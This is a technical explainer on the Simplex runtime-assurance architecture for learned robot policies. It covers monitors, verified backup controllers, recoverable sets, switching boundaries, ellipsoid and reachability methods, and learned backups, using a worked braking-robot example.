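# Runtime assurance for learned robot policies: switching to a verified backup controller and back

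## How a switching safety architecture works

Runtime assurance keeps a system safe during operation by monitoring an unverified component and overriding it when necessary. One of its main forms is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. A Simplex system has two controllers. In today's robots, the first is usually a learned policy, an unverified neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The second, the backup controller, is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the robot safe, though it may not finish the task. A trusted monitor selects which one controls the robot many times a second.

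The unverified component in a switching safety architecture can be a human pilot instead of a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, opens with a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

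### Why engineers do not simply verify the policy

Verifying a controller means showing that it meets its requirements in every situation its designers allow for. For a braking routine, this may take a page of algebra. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have made notable progress towards provably safe neural network controllers, but the complexity of these systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee. Testing is a poor substitute because acceptable failure rates can be too low to measure in practice. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at about one per billion flight hours, and a billion hours is more than 100,000 years.

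*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network that did well in testing can still fail in the field. The robot may meet objects that were not in its training data. An attacker may alter the input too slightly for a human to notice, yet cause the network to give a wrong output with very high confidence. Timing is a less obvious weakness, because graphics processors shorten a network's average response time but make individual delays vary widely. An otherwise good steering command can be wrong if it arrives late.

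Even a successful proof would cover only one version of the network, and retraining produces a new one. The proof would also depend on a model of the robot and its surroundings. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) says that autonomous systems often adopt a Simplex design partly because a formally verified controller can still behave unsafely in the real world if the model behind its proof is wrong.

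Simplex can keep a system safe without a proof that its main controller is correct. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has proved a slow bubble sort correct and also has a much faster program that nobody can verify. The system runs the fast program first, allowing it to rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in a single pass whether the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the system runs bubble sort instead, so the output is always correctly sorted.

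A motor command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha argues that the system can safely execute a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller can still handle the resulting state.

### One control period

For example, suppose a wheeled robot is driving straight at a wall at 2 m/s and must never touch it. The backup controller only brakes, slowing the robot at 2 m/s² until it stops. From 2 m/s, this takes one second and one metre. The monitor makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, an interval called the control period.

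Suppose the robot is 1.3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. At the start of the period, the system measures distance and speed, and the learned policy then proposes holding that speed. The monitor predicts that the robot would end the period 1.1 m from the wall, still moving at 2 m/s. The robot needs 1.0 m to stop from that speed, so the monitor accepts the proposal and the policy's command goes to the motors.

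One period later the policy again proposes to hold speed. That would put the robot 0.9 m from the wall with 1.0 m needed to stop. The switching condition, the test whose failure passes control to the backup controller, now fails. The monitor discards the proposal, the backup brakes, and the robot comes to rest 10 cm from the wall. (A separate return condition governs when the policy gets the robot back.)

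The result of the test depends on the proposed action as well as the robot's position. If the policy had proposed accelerating at 1 m/s² when the robot was 1.3 m from the wall, the robot would have ended the period 1.095 m from the wall at 2.1 m/s. It needs just over 1.10 m to stop from that speed, so the monitor would have rejected the action, though it accepted a steady speed from the same position. The monitor does not check whether driving towards the wall is a sensible way to do the task.

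For the architecture to work, the policy must not be able to interfere with the components that guard against it. Nesti and colleagues run the policy and these components on one chip but separate them with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated machines. The policy network runs under Linux on one side, while sensing, motor output, the monitor and the backup run on the other, normally under a real-time operating system. If the network misses its deadline, the monitor can treat that like any other fault and switch to the backup.

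### Safe now and already lost

Two sets of states carry the whole design. The safe set contains all states that satisfy the safety requirement at that instant. For the robot, that means every state in which it is not touching the wall, at any speed. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup controller keeps the robot in the safe set for all future time. If $S$ is the safe set and $\phi_b(t;x)$ is the state that the robot reaches after the backup has acted for time $t$ from state $x$, the recoverable set is

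$$R=\{x : \phi_b(t;x)\in S \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}.$$

The gap between the two sets is where robots get into trouble. At 0.8 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the robot has touched nothing and so is in the safe set. It is also certain to crash: with the brakes fully on from that moment, it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues call these inevitable collision states, and their own illustration is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A monitor that watched only for violations of the safety requirement would hand the backup a robot that no longer had room to stop. (The literature's vocabulary is a trap here. What Hobbs and colleagues call the "safe set" is the recoverable set, and their name for the safe set is the "constraint set".)

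Crenshaw (2008) makes the same distinction in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised. The example is a car 3 m from a wall and moving toward it at 3 m/s, which is safe now but will not be in a second. Crenshaw lets the complex controller act only under "high-confidence safety", meaning that using its command now will not prevent the simple controller from ensuring safety later.

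The recoverable set depends on the backup controller. If the robot's backup braked at 1 m/s², it would need 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, and the monitor would have to intervene far earlier, even with the same robot and wall. No backup's recoverable set can extend beyond the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some permissible sequence of actions keeps the system safe. A poor backup's recoverable set leaves out much of that kernel, so the policy can operate in fewer states.

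The safety argument follows from these definitions. The robot starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor accepts a proposal from the policy only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the backup takes over, which by definition keeps the robot inside the recoverable set. Nobody has to verify the policy, because the argument doesn't depend on how good it is.

The safety argument still depends on the braking model and the sensors. If the floor is wet and the brakes manage only 1.5 m/s², the robot that began braking 1.1 m from the wall hits it at about 0.8 m/s, even though the monitor worked as designed. Crenshaw acknowledges that the Simplex architecture could not have protected an early pendulum-balancing prototype from a faulty sensor. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system's safety, but does not excuse having no confidence in the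 primary controller.

### From safe upgrades to learned policies

Simplex originally addressed industrial software that nobody dared to change. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality and had demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager would not install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

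Critical systems of the time guarded against failure by running copies of the same software on several computers and taking the majority's output. This does not protect against a design error, because every copy contains it. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the rest outvote them, but if engineers upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

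Their solution was analytic redundancy, in which two components may produce different outputs as long as both satisfy the same requirements. An oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin are redundant in this way because both keep a passenger alive. The system can then judge a new controller by its effect on the machine, without comparing its commands with another controller's. To demonstrate this, the group had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if their changes contained bugs. By the group's account, these changes could improve the control performance but never degrade it.

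*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a deposition process used in making semiconductors. The same group's *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998) derived the logic that picks a controller in each sampling period, the same loop the robot above goes through.

*Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) turned this into a general principle. It questions the common belief that software diversity makes a system robust, and proposes using a simple component to keep a complex one within bounds. Sha's favourite real example, judging by the 2008 paper, is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have more than 25 years of service. Under the normal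 controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary one can handle.

Learned controllers fitted this scheme with almost no change to the diagram. Nesti and colleagues trace its use from testing new controllers and updating software online, through work on security and safety, to deep learning and reinforcement learning; their own tests used a pendulum and a rover. The status of the unverified component did change. In 1995, Sha and colleagues expected engineers to relax the runtime safeguards on a new component as its risk fell. Nesti and colleagues treat the network as untrustworthy by definition, so the backup and the monitor become permanent parts of the robot, and needless interventions remain a problem for as long as it operates.

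Much of the later work tries to limit how often the backup has to take over. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an earlier variant called Neural Simplex reduces unnecessary handovers by letting the safe controller pass limited information to the complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to perception. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives a mobile robot several candidate backups to enlarge the region in which the unverified controller may act. In real-world runs, the unverified controller included a network trained to imitate demonstrations.

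The unverified side has grown well beyond a single network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "controller" that may include perception, a world model, reasoning and planning, with large pretrained models performing some of these functions. The backup only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, and it can give up everything else. Crenshaw calls Simplex useless for tasks where safety cannot be separated from the rest of the task in this way.

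### Replacing an action or correcting it

Switching is a crude intervention. At 1.1 m from the wall, the policy proposed holding its speed, but the backup braked hard. Active set invariance filtering, the other main family of methods in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues, changes the proposed action as little as possible. In every period, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the actions that keep the system inside a chosen set of recoverable states, the one closest to the policy's proposal.

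For the robot at 1.1 m, the mildest acceptable correction is to brake at just under 1 m/s² for one period, about half of what the backup would command. This leaves no margin, so from the next period on, the robot has to brake at the full 2 m/s² all the way to the wall. Practical filters therefore start to tighten the constraint while the robot is still some distance from the boundary. The designer chooses how early the correction begins, and an earlier start makes it gentler.

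Hobbs and colleagues tested both switching and filtering on a problem much like this one, in which a vehicle starts at rest and the primary controller commands full acceleration towards an obstacle. Both methods kept the vehicle to similar regions. The filters were slightly more conservative because of that early tightening, and they intervened gradually, whereas the switching versions jumped from full acceleration to full deceleration. Such jumps can wear out actuators and jolt passengers, especially if the system chatters, meaning it switches rapidly back and forth between the two controllers.

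A filter produces smoother motion than switching, but it needs derivatives of the robot's dynamics and generally more computing power. The standard version in the survey also assumes that the control input enters the equations of motion linearly. Switching needs a backup and a yes-or-no test of whether that backup would still succeed. The backup can be almost anything, including an emergency-stop routine the robot already has.

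## Choosing the safety requirement and the backup controller

A monitor can protect a robot only from hazards that its designers have written down, and it needs them as numbers. "Do not hit anything" becomes a list of functions $h_1,\dots,h_N$ of the robot's state, each of which stays at or above zero as long as one particular hazard is absent. The safe set is then

$$S=\{x : h_i(x)\ge 0 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

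For the robot driving at the wall, the state $x$ consists of its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$. The safety requirement needs only one function, $h_1(x)=d$, minus a small margin for sensor error that the arithmetic here ignores. Some requirements limit the command rather than the state. For example, if the robot carries a tray of glasses that tips when it brakes harder than 1 m/s², the braking limit can't be expressed as a condition on distance and speed. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) keeps limits on commands in a separate set. It also lets the safe set change over time, which is necessary when an obstacle moves.

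Every later proof is about $S$, so the proof doesn't cover a hazard left out of $S$. For example, a second robot might follow 0.6 m behind the first, also at 2 m/s, and take half a second to react before it brakes at 2 m/s². The follower travels 2 m before stopping, but the robot in front stops within 1 m, so the two collide. The monitor worked and the first robot never touched the wall, but the backup caused a collision. If the designers had included the gap behind the robot in $S$, they would have found that full braking was the wrong backup here. Braking at 1.4 m/s² from 1.43 m away avoids both the wall and the follower.

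Runtime checks for self-driving cars mostly cover collisions, the drivable area and whether a local manoeuvre is feasible, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). A command can pass all of these checks and still send the car into a restricted region. Whether such a requirement belongs in the safe set depends on the consequences of violating it. For example, a flat battery is a nuisance for a warehouse robot but makes a drone crash. Adding a requirement can shrink the recoverable set of a given backup but never enlarge it.

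### What a backup has to provide

The recoverable set is defined over all future time, which can't be checked step by step. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) solves this by defining the set using a terminal set $S_0$ inside the safe set. Once the robot is in $S_0$, the backup keeps it there forever. From the rest of the recoverable set, the backup brings the robot into $S_0$ within a fixed time $T_B$ without leaving the safe set. For the braking robot, $S_0$ contains the states in which it is at rest and clear of the wall, and a $T_B$ of one second is long enough to stop from any speed up to 2 m/s. The engineer then has to check one second of motion and argue that a stopped robot stays stopped, which is false on a ramp if the brakes release.

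A backup should also need fewer sensors and less computing than the policy does. The braking routine needs no camera and almost no computing. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) describes a secondary controller that reads only the sensors its designers assume an attacker cannot reach. Where processor time is scarce, *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* proposes several versions of the backup that run at different rates. The system can switch to a slower version as it gets further from danger, which frees the processor for other work.

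It is hard to make the safety components independent of the policy's faults. Separate software doesn't help if the policy and the safety components all rely on a depth camera that cannot detect a glass door. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, also warn that physical failures can change a system's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) observes that restoring an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. It also recommends that engineers recheck detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery together after any change to the policy, monitor or backup.

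### Why a larger recoverable set means fewer interventions

With a larger recoverable set, the monitor rejects fewer commands. Kim and colleagues compare safety mechanisms by their "filter-inactive set", the states in which the mechanism does not change the policy's command.

A robot that brakes at a rate $a$ can stop within distance $d$ from any speed up to $\sqrt{2ad}$. At 1.5 m from the wall, this limit is 2.4 m/s for a backup that brakes at 2 m/s² and 1.7 m/s for one that brakes at 1 m/s². Suppose the robot fetches goods from a shelf 1.5 m from the wall, and its policy approaches at 2 m/s before slowing down. Only the weaker backup has to intervene during the approach, and it does so on every trip.

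Assuming that the backup controller can brake harder enlarges the recoverable set, but the assumption holds only if the floor provides enough grip. At 3 m/s², for example, the calculated stopping distance from 2 m/s falls to 0.67 m. Berrueta and colleagues point out that models are least reliable at the edge of what a robot can do, such as when its tyres saturate. The designer therefore wants the largest recoverable set that the evidence supports, which usually means assuming weaker braking than the robot can achieve in good conditions.

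### Stopping, holding, retreating and following a path

Stopping suits a wheeled robot because the final state is easy to define and needs almost no further control. But stopping assumes that the hazard will not move toward the robot. If a forklift is approaching, a backup that retreats may be better, provided a sensor shows that the space behind the robot is clear. Retreating from a fixed wall gains nothing over stopping, because the robot has to stop before it can reverse.

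A drone can hold its position by hovering only while it has a position estimate and battery power. Hovering is therefore not safe indefinitely, so the backup controller has to land the drone eventually.

Following a stored path lets the robot go around an obstacle instead of stopping. Suppose the obstacle is a post that the robot can clear by moving 0.3 m sideways, and that the robot can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when either turning or braking. At 2 m/s, swerving takes about 1.05 m of forward travel and braking takes 1 m. At 4 m/s, swerving takes 2.2 m and braking takes 4 m. Braking is better for a wide wall, because turning through a right angle takes twice the forward distance of a straight stop.

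With these figures, a monitor that relies on a braking backup would interrupt a policy 4 m from the post even if the policy was about to swerve safely at 3 m. Extra braking would not eliminate such unnecessary interruptions. The monitor tests only whether the backup could rescue the robot, ignoring what the policy would have done, an approach Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup."

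A stored path can be unsafe if the map is wrong or a new obstacle, such as a parked trolley, blocks the path, but it lets the robot keep moving. Berrueta and colleagues certify a tube of states around a reference trajectory and show that the recovery controller converges to the trajectory from any state in the tube. They tested the controller on a full-scale IndyNXT autonomous racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive racing line at the limits of handling.

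### Where stopping is dangerous

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats a safe stop as only one possible aim of recovery. It is the wrong aim for some machines, such as fixed-wing aircraft, which need airspeed to stay up. The F-16's collision avoidance system therefore leaves the aircraft flying. Even to hold position, a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle. A small one flying at 20 m/s and banked at 45° needs a circle with a radius of about 41 m, and all of that airspace has to be clear.

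A walking robot that freezes its joints in mid-stride will probably fall. In the simplest model of walking, an inverted pendulum of constant height $h$, a robot moving at speed $v$ comes to rest only if it places a foot $v\sqrt{h/g}$ ahead of its centre of mass. At 1 m/s, with the centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground, this distance is 0.3 m. Stopping may therefore take one or more well-placed steps, and it fails if there is a hole where the foot has to go.

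For an arm carrying a load, the hazards of stopping depend on whether the motors keep power. Holding 5 kg at a reach of 0.8 m takes about 39 N·m of torque for the load alone. Cutting the power removes that torque, so the arm sags unless it has mechanical brakes. The gripper may also open. A sudden halt with the power on can spill a liquid or set a hanging load swinging, and the arm may come to rest with the load above somebody's head.

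### The ellipsoid construction

The braking robot's recoverable set fits in one formula. A pendulum balanced on a cart has four state variables, and it falls over if the motor just stops. Seto and Sha examined this system in a 1999 case study, and their method became the classic way to design a backup together with its recoverable set. *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) summarises the method's inputs and outputs.

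The method starts from a linear model, $\dot{x}=Ax+Bu$. The vector $x$ lists the system's deviations from a target state, such as a cart at the centre of its track with the pendulum upright. The matrix $A$ describes how these deviations change on their own, and $B$ describes the effect of the command $u$. The designer also supplies the constraints, each in the form $a_j^{T}x\le 1$.

The method returns two matrices, $K$ and $P$. The gain $K$ defines the backup controller, $u=Kx$, which computes each command as a weighted sum of the deviations. The matrix $P$ defines the function $V(x)=x^{T}Px$, which measures how far the system is from its target. The states with $V(x)<1$ form an ellipsoid. If $V$ decreases along every motion under the backup controller, a system that starts inside the ellipsoid stays there. If the ellipsoid also lies within the constraints, every state in it is recoverable.

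The condition that $V$ falls is

$$(A+BK)^{T}P+P(A+BK)\prec 0,$$

where $M\prec 0$ means that $x^{T}Mx$ is negative for every nonzero $x$. The unknowns $K$ and $P$ multiply each other here, which makes them hard to find. Setting $Q=P^{-1}$ and $Y=KQ$ turns the condition into

$$AQ+QA^{T}+BY+Y^{T}B^{T}\prec 0.$$

The unknown matrices now appear only linearly, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Each constraint becomes $a_j^{T}Qa_j\le 1$, because $\sqrt{a_j^{T}Qa_j}$ is the largest value of $a_j^{T}x$ in the ellipsoid. A motor limit becomes another linear matrix inequality, since the command is $Kx$. Among all solutions, the solver finds the $Q$ with the largest determinant, which gives the ellipsoid with the largest volume. The gain is then $K=YQ^{-1}$.

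The robot and the wall make a small example. Let the backup steer the robot to a parking point 1 m from the wall. Let $x_1$ be how far the robot is past that point and $x_2$ its speed towards the wall. The robot must keep $x_1$ below 1 m and its acceleration within 2 m/s² in either direction. One solution, though not the largest, is

$$u=-1.8x_1-1.2x_2,\qquad V=1.5x_1^2+x_1x_2+0.5x_2^2.$$

The derivative of $V$ along the motion is $\dot V=-1.8x_1^2-0.2x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at the parking point. Inside the ellipse, $x_1$ stays below 1 m and the command never exceeds 1.8 m/s², so the robot meets both constraints.

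This certificate is conservative. At the parking point, the ellipse allows speeds up to 1.4 m/s, although plain braking could stop the robot in time from 2 m/s. The ellipse also excludes some safe states, such as being at rest 3 m from the wall, because it is bounded even on the side away from the wall. The designer therefore has to move the parking point along with the robot or use several ellipses.

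Bak and colleagues give two reasons for this pessimism. First, the method always keeps the motor below its limit, though many recoveries would succeed with the motor at full power. Second, the ellipsoid leaves out recoverable states, and this gets worse as the number of state variables grows. A ball fills 79% of the square around it in two dimensions but only 0.25% of the corresponding box in ten. On the four-variable pendulum, their simulations indicated that an ideal switching rule could enlarge the complex controller's region by 247% over the ellipsoid design. *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) adds that the original method accounted for motor limits but not for disturbances, so its guarantee doesn't cover a gust or a push.

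The basic inequality also sets no deadline for recovery. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* requires $V$ to fall by at least a fraction $\alpha$ in every control period, and calculates the smallest adequate $\alpha$ as

$$\alpha_{\text{ref}}=1-\left(\frac{r_P}{r_S}\right)^{2/k}.$$

Here $r_P$ is the distance from the target to the nearest edge of the region where the main controller normally works, $r_S$ is the distance to the farthest edge of the safe region, and $k$ is the number of control periods allowed. If $r_S$ is four times $r_P$ and the backup has ten periods, $V$ must fall by 24% per period. The derivation omits a constant that depends on how elongated the ellipsoid is. For the robot's ellipse above, that constant is about 2.4, so at the deadline the robot could still be more than twice as far from its target as the formula implies.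 Berrueta and colleagues include the equivalent factor in their bound.

Their recovery tube extends the same idea to a moving target. If the target is fixed and a constant matrix replaces $P$, the tube is again an ellipsoid. A varying matrix allows other shapes, and their synthesis method enlarges the tube step by step towards the viability kernel.

### Learned backups

The ellipsoid requires a model that is close to linear near the target, and such a model may not exist for a running quadruped or a robot hand in a cluttered bin. An obvious response is to train the backup controller too.

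*Recovery RL* (2020) uses two policies. The task policy optimises only the task reward, and a recovery policy takes over when a violation is likely and guides the robot back to safety. Before the task policy starts learning, the system uses previously collected data to learn where violations happen. The tests covered six simulated domains, including two contact-heavy manipulation tasks, and an image-based obstacle avoidance task on a physical robot. Recovery RL beat five earlier methods that trained one policy for both task performance and safety. By the paper's measure, it traded violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and three times more efficiently on the physical robot. This is useful for training a robot with fewer accidents, but the results only show how often violations occur and do not establish a region in which they cannot occur.

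*Agile But Safe* (2024) applies a similar division to a fast-moving quadruped. Its agile policy learns some collision avoidance from its rewards, but this does not ensure safety. A second network therefore estimates a reach-avoid value, a score for whether the robot will reach its goal without a collision. When the score predicts failure, a recovery policy takes over and uses the same values to move the robot out of danger. To train the value network, the researchers first record the agile policy's runs and then fit the network to them, using a reduced set of observations so that it generalises better.

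This learned value predicts whether the agile policy will fail, whereas a Simplex monitor checks whether the backup would succeed. The quadruped's test avoids the excess caution that Kim and colleagues describe, because it doesn't trigger a switch when it predicts that the policy will swerve safely. However, the warning may come too late. The value may not predict failure until the robot is 0.8 m from the wall at 2 m/s, when no backup with the wheeled robot's brakes could stop in time. Retraining the agile policy also makes the value out of date, because it was learned for that specific policy, but doesn't change a Simplex backup's recoverable set.

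A learned backup removes the central step of the safety argument. Its recoverable set still exists, but nobody knows where the boundary is, so the argument has to rely on a network's estimate that the next state is recoverable. The risk of failure also grows with the number of interventions. If the backup fails in one of every 1,000 interventions, independently each time, a robot that needs 1,000 interventions has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A learned backup is also less independent of the policy, since two networks trained in the same simulator may share its errors about friction. *Who Improves the Robot?* notes that learned behaviours for returning a robot to a good state need physical trials of their own and can fail.

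Two designs from 2026 keep the guarantee by placing stricter requirements on the backup. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns both the task policy and a statistical model of the robot's dynamics, which attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The backup is a linear feedback controller of the same $u=Kx$ form as above. The safety proof relies only on this backup and the uncertainty analysis, so it holds for any task policy. However, the method assumes that somebody has already supplied the linear backup and a set in which it keeps the robot, and supplying both is most of the problem for a quadruped. Berrueta and colleagues allow learned components in the recovery controller, but the complete controller must satisfy their convergence condition throughout the tube.

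Hobbs and colleagues describe another way to use an unverified backup. The system predicts the backup's motion while the robot runs and keeps the most recent trajectory that passed the safety check. A learned backup can then propose trajectories without anyone having to trust the network. However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prediction model, and for the quadruped or the robot hand, the backup was trained because the available model was poor.

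## Computing the switching boundary in advance

Engineers who know the backup's recoverable set still have to work out when the monitor should switch, because the monitor decides only once per control period and the robot keeps moving in between. They can often do this calculation before the robot runs at all. The result is a boundary in the space of states, and during operation the monitor only has to look up which side of it the robot is on. (Other monitors predict the backup's motion afresh in every period.)

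### Looking one period ahead

If the monitor lets the policy act, it can't change its mind until the next decision, a time $T$ later. So it should let the policy act only if every state that the robot could reach in that period lies in the recoverable set $R$. Write $\mathrm{Reach}_{\le T}(x,U)$ for the states that the robot can reach from $x$ within time $T$ when its commands come from a set $U$. The switching condition is then

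$$\mathrm{Reach}_{\le T}(x,U)\subseteq R.$$

If $U$ contains every command the motors can carry out, the test depends only on the robot's state, so engineers can compute it in advance and it holds for any policy. If $U$ contains only the command the policy has just proposed, the test is less cautious, but the monitor has to take each new command into account.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly looser rule. The system must avoid unsafe states throughout the period, but it only has to be recoverable at the end. It may pass through states from which the backup would fail, since the monitor could not have switched to the backup at those moments. For the robot driving at a wall, the two rules give the same result. The gap that would remain after an emergency stop shrinks whenever the robot is not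 braking fully, so the end of the period is the worst moment.

A monitor that switches to the backup only at the edge of the safe set does so when the robot is already touching the wall. Looking ahead for a collision may still leave too little time to stop. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design that simulates the unverified controller over a fixed horizon and switches if the simulation enters an unsafe state. It gives counterexamples in which, because of inertia and delays, the backup takes over too late to avoid an unsafe state. Suppose the robot holds a speed of 2 m/s and the monitor looks 0.4 seconds ahead. The monitor predicts no collision until the robot is 0.8 m from the wall, but the robot needs 1 m to stop. A horizon of 0.6 seconds would be enough at this speed, but at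 4 m/s the monitor would need 1.1 seconds.

The edge of the recoverable set is also too late to switch. At 1 m/s the robot needs 0.25 m to stop. Suppose the monitor finds it 0.26 m from the wall, just inside the recoverable set, and lets the policy accelerate at 1 m/s². One period later the robot is 0.155 m from the wall, moving at 1.1 m/s, and needs 0.3025 m to stop. Even with the backup braking as hard as it can, the robot hits the wall at 0.77 m/s.

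### The boundary for the braking robot

For this robot, the one-period rule reduces to a formula. Let $d$ be the gap to the obstacle and $v$ the robot's speed. The policy can accelerate at up to $a=1$ m/s², the backup brakes at $b=2$ m/s², and the period is $T=0.1$ s. In the worst case the policy accelerates for the whole period. The robot covers $vT+aT^2/2$ and reaches a speed of $v+aT$, from which it needs another $(v+aT)^2/(2b)$ to stop. The policy may therefore act only if

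$$d\ \ge\ vT+\frac{aT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

At 1 m/s the right-hand side is 0.105 + 0.3025 = 0.4075 m, which is 0.1575 m more than the 0.25 m needed to brake from that speed. The robot travels 0.105 m of this extra distance during the period, and the other 0.0525 m is the increase in braking distance from the higher speed.

| Speed | Bare braking distance | Gap needed if the policy holds its speed | Gap needed if the policy accelerates at 1 m/s² |
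|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.0625 m | 0.1125 m | 0.145 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.35 m | 0.4075 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.20 m | 1.3075 m |
| 3 m/s | 2.25 m | 2.55 m | 2.7075 m |

In the first example, the monitor let the policy hold its speed at 2 m/s and 1.3 m from the wall. A monitor that accounts for every possible command has to switch at that point, because the gap is 7.5 mm too small.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved the same condition with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. They write it as

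$$d>\frac{v^2}{2b}+\left(\frac{a}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{a}{2}T^2+Tv\right),$$

which separates the braking distance from the margin for one period and again gives 0.4075 m. Their proof treats the speed, acceleration, braking and period as symbols, so it covers every choice of values, and it allows the robot to drive along curves. To keep the algebra manageable, they measure distance along whichever of the two coordinate axes shows the larger separation. An obstacle on the diagonal must then be up to 41% further away than the formula requires, or 0.58 m at 1 m/s.

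Mitsch and colleagues also extend the condition to obstacles that move at up to a known speed. If a forklift may approach at 1 m/s, the robot moving at 1 m/s needs a gap of 1.06 m, because the forklift can cover 0.65 m before the robot stops. The proof guarantees only that the robot will be stationary when any collision happens. A stronger version also leaves the forklift room to brake, which requires assumptions about its driver's reaction time and its brakes.

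### Reachability of a hybrid automaton

Few robots have a stopping distance given by a one-line formula. Suppose the backup controller brakes at 2 m/s² above 1 m/s and at 1 m/s² below it, to avoid jolting the robot's load. A hybrid automaton can describe this robot using a set of modes, each with its own equations of motion, and rules for jumping between them. Here the modes are "policy in charge", "hard braking" and "gentle braking". The monitor triggers the jump out of "policy in charge", and the robot moves from hard to gentle braking when its speed falls to 1 m/s.

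The inputs to the calculation are the automaton, the range of commands the policy might issue, the safe set and the control period. The calculation then has two stages:

1. Find every state from which the backup, with all its jumps, eventually leaves the safe set. These are the unrecoverable states.
2. Find every state from which some command could bring the robot into an unrecoverable state within one period. In these states the monitor must switch.

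At 1 m/s, the backup needs 0.5 m to stop with gentle braking. The switching boundary is at 0.6575 m because the policy could first accelerate to 1.1 m/s. The robot would travel 0.105 m while accelerating, 0.0525 m while the backup braked hard to bring it back to 1 m/s, and then the 0.5 m of gentle braking.

A reachability tool tracks whole regions of states, such as boxes, because there are infinitely many individual states, and it rounds the regions outwards. For the original braking robot, one box might cover gaps from 1.30 to 1.35 m and speeds from 1.9 to 2.0 m/s. The worst corner, 1.30 m at 2.0 m/s, fails the test, so the tool marks the whole box for switching, even though the robot would need only about 1.2 m at 1.9 m/s. The output is a list of boxes that the monitor can search quickly. With boxes of this size, a robot with a range of 5 m and a top speed of 3 m/s needs 3,000 of them.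 Smaller boxes mark fewer safe states for switching but take longer to compute, and the outward rounding accumulates over a long recovery.

*Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems* (Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues, 2011) proposed confining controllers that are impractical to verify, such as software from an outside contractor. The calculation above works for such controllers because it needs only the limits on their commands and trustworthy equations for the robot and the backup.

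The shape of the regions affects the amount of computation as much as the number of regions does. Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013) developed two versions of a related reachability algorithm. The version that uses ellipsoids scales well with the number of state variables but works only for linear dynamics, whereas the version for nonlinear systems scales poorly.

### Hamilton–Jacobi value functions

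That nonlinear version belongs to a family of methods that treat safety as a game. One player chooses the robot's commands to keep it safe, while an opponent chooses disturbances, such as gusts or slopes, to make it fail. Let $l(x)$ be negative exactly when the robot violates the safety requirement. The value $V(x)$ is the lowest level that $l$ reaches if both players play perfectly from state $x$. If $V(x)\ge 0$, some sequence of commands keeps the robot safe against every disturbance in the model.

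For the robot and the wall, $l$ is the gap $d$, and the best action is to brake fully. The value is the gap left when the robot stops, $V=d-v^2/4$. At a speed of 2 m/s, $V$ is 0.3 m if the gap is 1.3 m and −0.2 m if the gap is 0.8 m. If a sloping floor can weaken the braking by up to 0.5 m/s², the value becomes $d-v^2/3$ and the recoverable set shrinks.

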